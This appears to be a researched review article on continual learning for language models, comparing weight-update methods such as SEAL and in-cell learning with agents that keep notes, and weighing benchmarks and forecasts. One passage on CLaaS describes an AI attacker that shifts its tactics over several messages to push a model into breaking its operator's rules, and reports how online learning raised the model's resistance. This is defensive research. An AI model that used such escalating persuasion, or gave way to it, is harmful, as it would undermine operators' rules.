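*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that updates a model's weights by training it on notes it writes itself. Students, similarly, often learn more from writing their own notes than from rereading a textbook. The model reads a passage and writes out what follows from it. After it trains on these notes, the researchers ask it questions without showing the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards it for writing the notes that helped it answer best.

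A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of such questions before any update and only 33.5% after training on the passage itself. With notes it had learned to write, it reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes by the much stronger GPT-4.1. However, when Zweiger and colleagues gave it one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. Judging each set of notes meant training and testing a new version of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. Every passage also needed questions with known answers.

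Wang and colleagues build on SEAL by letting a model choose which of its own layers to update. The model is rewarded for what it learns from a new passage, minus a penalty for what it forgets of earlier ones. It learned to pick only a few layers and forgot less than a model updated by ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The layers it chose to update tended to have high Fisher information, whereas elastic weight consolidation protects weights with high Fisher information from change, so it is not obvious which parts of a network should stay fixed.

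### Layers that learn at different speeds

Other researchers want to change the architecture. Titans, a design from Google, contains a small memory network whose weights keep changing while the model is in use. The weights change most when the incoming text is hard to predict, and older memories gradually fade. *Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, extends this to a series of memory layers that update at different rates. The fast layers adapt within a conversation while the slow ones rarely change, so new material does not immediately overwrite old knowledge.

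*Nested Learning* tests its model, Hope, on language modelling, long documents and continual learning, and reports improvements over transformers. But reading a long document is a much easier test than months of varied work. Updating layers at different speeds also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because anything worth keeping eventually has to pass from a fast layer into a slow one, and that update can damage what the slow layer already stores.

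### Twenty facts in a row

Most of these experiments measure forgetting after one or a few new tasks. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, July 2026) tested longer sequences by teaching a model with 4 billion weights 20 invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model then had to use the fact, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

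When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning the last one. It answered 46% correctly when training used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. On a second set of invented facts, it scored 3% with the fixed formats and 37% with the varied examples.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether training on varied examples stores a fact more firmly. They taught one fact, then ten others, and varied the training for each part separately.

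| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The table shows how often the model could still answer questions about the first fact. This depended on how the model learned the later facts, while how it had learned the first one made no clear difference. A developer who wants to preserve old knowledge should therefore focus mainly on the new training.

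Forgotten facts also left traces. When the model got every question about a fact wrong, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained in training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained a fact that the model had learned later. The old fact may therefore still be in the weights, with newer facts interfering when the model answers. The evidence is indirect, because nobody showed that the lost answers could be recovered.

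Some of the other methods did worse here than in their own papers. On-policy distillation, a close relative of Shenfeld's self-distillation, preserved 27% to 31% of the answers, more than the 13% for distillation on the teacher's text but less than plain fine-tuning on varied examples. Forcing each new LoRA adapter to change the weights in different directions from the earlier ones brought no clear benefit. The invented facts mostly contradicted what the model had already learned, which may make them unusually hard to store. Training on one repeated sentence also changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so variety may help partly because it leads to smaller updates.

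Even 46% is poor for 20 facts, given that the unmodified model gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time when the relevant fact was in its prompt. However, none of these runs included rehearsal of earlier facts, and rehearsal made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' work.

### Updates with rehearsal

Liu and colleagues designed in-cell learning for models that a developer has compressed by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. If those values were whole numbers, a stored 3 would stand for anything between 2.5 and 3.5, and in-cell learning could move that weight to 3.3 but not to 3.6. The method stores the change in a separate file, and deleting that file undoes the update. Rounding the updated weights also gives back the published model exactly.

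After five later updates without rehearsal, the model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from its first task. When the researchers added rehearsal by mixing a sample of the earlier tasks' material into each update, it retained 84.8%, which they describe as the largest effect of any change in their experiments. But a model can retain most of what it learned and still know little. After the sequence with rehearsal, the model recalled 31.0% of the 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% when it was trained on all of them at once.

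A longer procedure combined rehearsal with rounding the weights again after every second task, which makes room for further changes but produces a new model file. At the end of two runs, a model with 8 billion weights retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task, but its plasticity, or ability to learn new material, declined. The share of a new task's facts that it could recall immediately after training on them fell from 76% on the first task to 38% on the sixth in one run, and from 82% to 45% in the other.

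Part of the reason is that each update shrinks the interval in which a weight can move. This cannot explain everything, because a comparison run in which the intervals never shrank still lost three quarters as much. Old abilities outside the six tasks also declined. In the first of the two runs, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 percentage points.

### From experiments to products

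The evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones and mostly from short sequences.

| Method | Weights in the language model | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal) | 3 billion | One new task at a time |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion | Three skills in succession |
| Sparse memory updates | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts in succession |
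| SEAL | 7 billion | A stream of passages |
| Varied examples (O'Neill and colleagues) | 4 billion | 20 facts in succession |
| In-cell learning with rehearsal | 8 billion | Six tasks in succession |

The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 200 times as many weights as the biggest model in this table. It is unclear whether larger models forget more or less. *RL's Razor* cites earlier work as evidence that larger models are more robust, while *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) cites one of the same studies as evidence that larger models forget more. Self-distillation worked better in larger models, up to 14 billion weights, the largest size tested. Developers of the largest models may have unpublished results, but outsiders cannot evaluate them.

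A deployed agent also gets much less feedback than a model in training. Group relative policy optimisation compares several attempts at the same problem, but the travel company's agent cannot issue the same refund several times to compare the results. Most customers will not report how well it did, and a complaint may arrive weeks later.

CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", shows that a model can learn from one attempt per case. Another AI system tried, over several messages, to talk a model with 8 billion weights into breaking its operator's rules, and changed its tactics as the model improved. CLaaS trained a LoRA adapter while the model was in use, reusing each conversation for several updates. After 100 scenarios, the model resisted 75% of the attacks, compared with 27% without learning and 24% when it had earlier cases in its context window instead. Reusing conversations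 for too long made training unstable. The model also had the advantage of a program that checked every reply against the rules, which real agents often lack.

Cost is another obstacle to giving every customer a model that learns from them. Fallah and colleagues used two Nvidia H100 processors for their one small model, one to answer and one to train. Storage is less of a problem. For models of about 30 billion weights, the separate files used in in-cell learning take up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, so a million customers with 0.2 gigabytes each would need 200 terabytes. But chatbots are cheap to run partly because one copy of the weights serves many people at once, and giving each customer their own weights would lose some of that saving.

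The hardest obstacle may be testing. Before a release, a developer checks whether the model helps with dangerous requests, and customers check whether it works with their software. Those results describe only the weights that were tested. Liu and colleagues consider losing this certification a bigger drawback of learning after release than the computing time. Their method preserves the tested version so that an operator can return to it, but they do not claim that its test results apply to the updated model. If a million customers each had their own weights, the developer would have a million models to test, and each would change with every update.

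## Learning from experience with fixed weights

A developer can avoid testing a million different models by keeping the weights fixed and letting each customer's agent keep notes. The travel company's agent would save what it learned after every job and load the relevant notes before the next one. This can count as continual learning if the term means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier gains, wherever the system stores the improvement. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, takes the same broad view and covers memory systems and libraries of saved skills alongside weight updates. Transformer defines learning as a change to the weights, so it would not count saved notes.

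The premise that learning requires a lasting change to the weights may be just a definition, in which case it implies nothing about what an agent can do. It is more interesting as a claim that some improvements can be stored in weights but not in notes.

### A clerk who keeps notes

Suppose an experienced clerk at the travel company can no longer form new memories but keeps an excellent notebook. If a hotel in Goa changes its refund deadline to 48 hours, she writes that down and looks it up when she needs it. The notebook is as good as memory for remembering a fact, provided she can find the entry.

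Reusing a lesson is harder. After an expensive mistake, she writes a note to check the hotel dates before confirming a changed flight. Three months later, a customer changes a train booking that connects to a hired car. The note helps only if she thinks to look for it and sees that the two cases are alike.

Now suppose the company moves her to Lisbon and she speaks no Portuguese. With a grammar and a dictionary she can slowly translate an email, but after a year of careful notes she still can't talk to a customer on the phone. Her notes can describe the skill, but she loses the effect of practice every night.

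The line between lessons and skills is blurred, because a good checklist may let the clerk handle complicated refunds as well as a colleague with ten years' experience. Unlike the clerk, a language model can read several novels' worth of notes before each job, and it already speaks Portuguese. Much of what it needs to learn at a new company may therefore be facts and lessons.

Researchers can partly distinguish remembered facts, reused lessons and acquired skills by choosing what to test. A system that only remembers facts does better when the same question is repeated. If it also improves on new cases, it has reused a lesson or acquired a skill. A skill should help even in cases that no stored note describes.

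### The case that notes are not enough

Dwarkesh Patel's objection comes partly from experience. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for producing his show. He found it hard to get humanlike work out of language models and blamed fundamental capabilities that they lack. A later essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, contains a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

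1. Many jobs require knowledge that a model can gain only by doing the job.
2. A context window cannot hold and use that knowledge as it accumulates.
3. Therefore the knowledge has to go into the weights.

Patel supports the first premise by pointing out that reinforcement learning works best when a developer can run thousands of attempts on identical copies of a task. This is easy with a software project but hard with a shop's website. Amazon, for example, would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, and nobody can replay the founding of a company. He thinks this difficulty helps explain why AI systems have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding. The premise is also plausible for the travel company, since no simulator contains its customers. But it doesn't establish how much an agent has to learn on the job, or whether notes could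 hold what it learns.

The second premise is partly about size. If the agent produces 60,000 tokens of work a day, it will produce 7.5 million in six months (125 working days), over seven times what a million-token window can hold. Patel adds that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases, whereas a growing store of context keeps everything. But an agent can also compress its experience by writing a summary, so Patel's premise holds only if such summaries lose too much information, which experiments can test.

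Old material can also interfere with new material inside the context window, even though no weights change. Li, Ding and Hu (2026) prove this for a simplified form of attention in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*. Suppose a prompt contains many examples of doubling a number, followed by equally many of multiplying it by four. The simplified attention gives every earlier example equal weight, so it multiplies the next number by about three, which is wrong under both rules. Further examples of each rule do not help, because the average stays the same. Real models can attend mainly to the relevant examples, so the proof does not show how large the risk is in practice.

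Another argument is that a model trained by imitation cannot have learned how to learn. For example, developers could train a transformer on a complete record of another network learning the Atari game Breakout, from random moves to expert play, then freeze the transformer's weights and ask it to improve at a new game in the same way. The other network improved by changing its weights over millions of steps. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary calculations and any text it had written. It might imitate a beginner or an expert well, but not the process by which a beginner becomes an expert.

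People who make this argument accept that in-context learning can replace a few weight updates, but they doubt that it can replace years of study. They note that no text placed in the context window of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would give it the abilities of GPT-5. That is surely true, but GPT-2 was poor at using any text it was given. The example shows that notes cannot make up for a weak model, though a strong model could still learn a lot from them.

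The argument is most convincing for learning on the scale of a new science and less convincing for what a clerk learns in the first six weeks, and it doesn't establish where the limit lies between the two. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned by imitation how to run experiments, then used them to find causal links it had never seen. Imitation can therefore teach at least a simple method of learning. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for taking notes that help it later.

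Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning requires a system to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting the old. A notebook meets the last requirement fairly easily, since adding a page does not erase the others. The other two require good judgement about what to learn, which a system that updates its weights needs just as much.

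### The case that notes are enough in practice

Patel also presents his opponents' view. Companies often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If an AI system could fit six months of experience into its context window and use it well, it wouldn't need to store that experience in its weights. On this view, it also doesn't matter that models need far more training examples than people do, because the developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations.

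Models tend to get worse as their context grows. Amodei told Patel that this may happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use it with long ones. Patel takes the remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei's explanation also suggests that training on longer contexts would help.

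Lambert may be right that larger systems will eventually match human learning, but he does not explain how in his forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer also quotes, makes the more modest claim that models would transform the economy even if they never learned continually. His claim is easier to defend, partly because it does not depend on whether notes are a substitute for learning.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) provides more direct evidence for notes. Each agent attempted 97 customer requests at a simulated bank, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, an agent with a memory could save a rule for what to do in a certain situation, and it could search its saved rules in later attempts.

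When Mistral Large learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, it succeeded 1.6 times as often with a memory as without one. When it also received the correct series of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often, and it solved 22 of the 84 requests that it had never solved without a memory. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model did better with the other's notes than with none, which shows that the improvement lay in the notes rather than in its weights.

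However, the agents faced the same requests again, so a saved correction could simply contain the answer. The version without corrections is more interesting because nobody gave the agent the solution, but its attempts varied, so it could improve by recording what worked when it happened to succeed. The study is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can reuse saved solutions, and weaker evidence that it can apply a lesson to a new case. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

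### A benchmark for improvement

A test of learning has to separate experience from general ability. A strong model may score 80% on every question in a series without learning anything, while a weaker one rises from 20% to 60%. In June 2026, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice. In one run it kept its experience from one problem to the next, and in the other it started afresh each time. The difference is the gain, which they divide by the most the system could have gained:

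normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without).

One of the six tasks is to answer 40 questions about an Amazon product database with deliberately obscure labels. To count the verified purchases of electronics, for example, an agent has to discover that electronics are group "g2" and that the column "vrf" records verification. It can search the database up to 15 times per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of those searches it used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that answers correctly after three searches gets 0.8, while one that remembers the labels and needs only one search gets 0.93.

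Halfway through, the database changes. For instance, a new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column stays in place, so an agent that relies on its earlier notes will report outdated prices.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 0.205 on these questions when it started from scratch and 0.551 when it kept its experience. Its normalised gain was therefore (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44%. The table compares it with other systems. "Plain context" keeps the whole history in the context window. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of advice.

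| System | Model | Database score without experience | Database score with experience | Gain on database task | Gain on all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 25% | 25.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 44% | 23.9% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 11% | 18.2% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 36% | 20.2% |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 24% | 20.1% |
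| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 7% | 8.6% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 19% | 7.8% |

Plain context produced the best overall gain, 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple method beats systems built to manage memory. It did beat the notepads and ACE, the most expensive system. But Mem0 matched plain context when run on the same model. On the database task, both Mem0 and Claude Code did clearly better than plain context, so the best way to store experience evidently depends on the task.

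Keeping notes can also make an agent perform worse. In a task of 120 poker hands against opponents with fixed habits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) when it treated every hand as its first, but about 115 when it kept a notepad. In a sales forecasting task, an agent decided from one round of feedback that it had overestimated demand for a bed, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 to 580. It had the earlier sales history but reacted mainly to the latest result.

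These failures show poor judgement about evidence, and updating the weights might not correct them. A model that draws the wrong lesson from one round of feedback would store that lesson in its weights, where it is harder to find and delete.

The benchmark tested no method that changes weights, so its results cannot show whether such a method would do better. The models it tested are also dated. On 25 November, the newest models on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

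### Practising a board game

Another test produced a clear negative result in July 2026 and a different result by October. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play the opening section of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The models had the rulebook and a place to keep notes. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. The models knew that only their last few playthroughs would count, so they could use the earlier ones to practise.

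Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that AI models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. One reason for the low scores was poor tactics. Damage in the game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 3.5 for random play, and got fewer than eight rounds a day.

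The models also explored too little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but the models mostly stuck to a few types of deck. With a strategy guide written by an experienced player, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later, more detailed guide helped more. The models could use good notes to some extent but did not write such notes themselves.

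Generality Labs, an outside auditor hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the test at the end of July. It praised the game as a benchmark but thought the set-up might hide some of the models' ability to learn. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and it suggested making the agents reorganise them regularly. According to the *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping notes in order as part of what the test should measure. This is reasonable, but it means that a low score may reflect poor note-keeping that a better scaffold could correct.

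Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play using a similar text interface between mid-July and mid-August, but two dropped out. They could play up to ten times over at most 60 paid hours, and the last two playthroughs counted. The highest score any person has reached is 21 out of 21. The participants came from the researchers' networks, so they may not be typical players.

GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped in September after it found a way to use one powerful card to avoid much of the game's damage and slow travel. Earlier models had played the card but had not used it to its full potential. The best human player had used the same approach as Astra. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick".

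Epoch AI checked several other leading models and found that banning the card made no significant difference to their scores. It also planned to keep testing new models with the card allowed. Both points weaken the objection that the ban unfairly changed the test just after a model did well on it, when a person had won the same way. Astra's jump is in any case ambiguous evidence of learning, because a strong player could notice the card's potential while reading the rules.

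A better measure compares a model's results with and without eight practice playthroughs. In both cases, the model gets two scored playthroughs, and its result is the better of the two scores. At the time of the audit, the difference made by practice was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were achieving two or three more.

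Claude Opus 5.5's weights did not change between playthroughs, so its improvement must have come from its notes and from the summaries that replace old text when the context window fills up. This shows that a system with fixed weights can improve with practice, and that the flat scores in July reflected the models of the time rather than a permanent limit of the design.

It is less clear what Claude Opus 5.5 learned. Models have to discover the 21 objectives, so a list of where to find them would raise the score even if the model played no better. If the model also lost fewer cards per round after practice, that would be better evidence of a skill.

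### Notes compared with weight updates

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an assistant retains of a long conversation about a software project. In each of three cycles, a summary compressed the conversation to a sixth of its length, and a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens followed. A model with 7 billion weights then answered questions about the original conversation from whatever remained in its context.

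In their alternative, which resembles sleep, another model extracts facts from the conversations and writes roughly 20 short practice dialogues for each fact. The assistant then trains a LoRA adapter on these dialogues and answers without notes.

| Kind of knowledge | No notes or training | After three summaries | After training | Whole conversation in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's general preferences | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
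| Corrections of mistakes | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Facts about the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |
| All questions | 11.8% | 36.8% | 80.4% | 90.1% |

The result supports Patel's worry about compression, since most of the loss came with the first summary, which cut accuracy to 43.2%. But an agent could save the original conversation and search it when needed instead of relying on repeated summaries, and full access to the conversation beat training overall. The adapter also learned from the original and later conversations together, so the experiment did not test whether a long series of nightly updates would cause forgetting. Most of the questions concerned facts, which are the easiest thing to record in notes.

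*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares a wider range of methods on a model with 8 billion weights. Two methods keep the weights fixed and improve the prompt, either by rewriting it (GEPA) or by adding to a playbook (ACE). Others use supervised fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning or context compression. No method did well on every kind of change.

| What changed | What worked well | What went wrong |
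|---|---|---|
| The task, from software tools to finance to biology | Self-distillation kept all three scores at or above their starting levels | Prompt rewriting improved finance quickly, then lost nearly all of the gain |
| Individual facts, taken from monthly copies of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning updated facts with little damage to the rest | Self-distillation damaged facts that had not changed |
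| Weak trends linking company reports to share prices | Self-distillation improved predictions for later years | Reinforcement learning and prompt methods got worse at them |

The version of self-distillation in this study pulls a model towards its own previous answers, which helps if those answers are still right but does harm if the facts have changed. Reinforcement learning can correct an outdated fact because it rewards the new answer, but share prices are so noisy that it often rewards a bad prediction that happened to come true. Prompt rewriting worked best for learning the new Wikipedia facts, but it reduced accuracy on others that should have stayed the same.

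In another test, agents carried out chains of actions in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised one model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger agent's work raised the smaller model's success from zero to 40%. These figures do not show which approach is better, because the models differed. Both did badly on ten-step chains.

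A small model that does not reason in writing may also be unusually bad at using notes, which would make the prompt methods look worse than they would in a leading model. The study did not test looking up changed facts in a database, the most obvious way to handle them. The travel company can correct one hotel's refund deadline there without changing anything else. Weight updates seem more promising for habits that thousands of jobs share, since no single note describes those well.

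### The forecast for 2026

Before 2026 began, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" that year, according to Transformer. Others were more cautious. Ali Behrouz, *Nested Learning*'s lead author, doubted that his own method would be enough to solve it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

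The public record to the end of November does not support Douglas's forecast. Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, still relies on its context for recent events. The preprint about a model that edits its own weights attracted attention, and Downes (2026) writes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that people may one day cite it as a major turning point. But the model's gains did not accumulate from one session to the next.

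Someone could defend Douglas by counting notes as a satisfying solution. Claude Opus 5.5's progress at the board game makes this defense more plausible than it was in July, but five extra objectives in one version of a test are limited evidence that the problem is solved. A laboratory may also have made unpublished progress.

Patel's forecast looks better so far. In a December 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would be real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also argued that either models would soon learn on the job by themselves, making much of their specialised training pointless, or general intelligence was not imminent. The 2026 results fall between these alternatives,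 because the best models now learn something from their own notes but still depend on what developers taught them beforehand.
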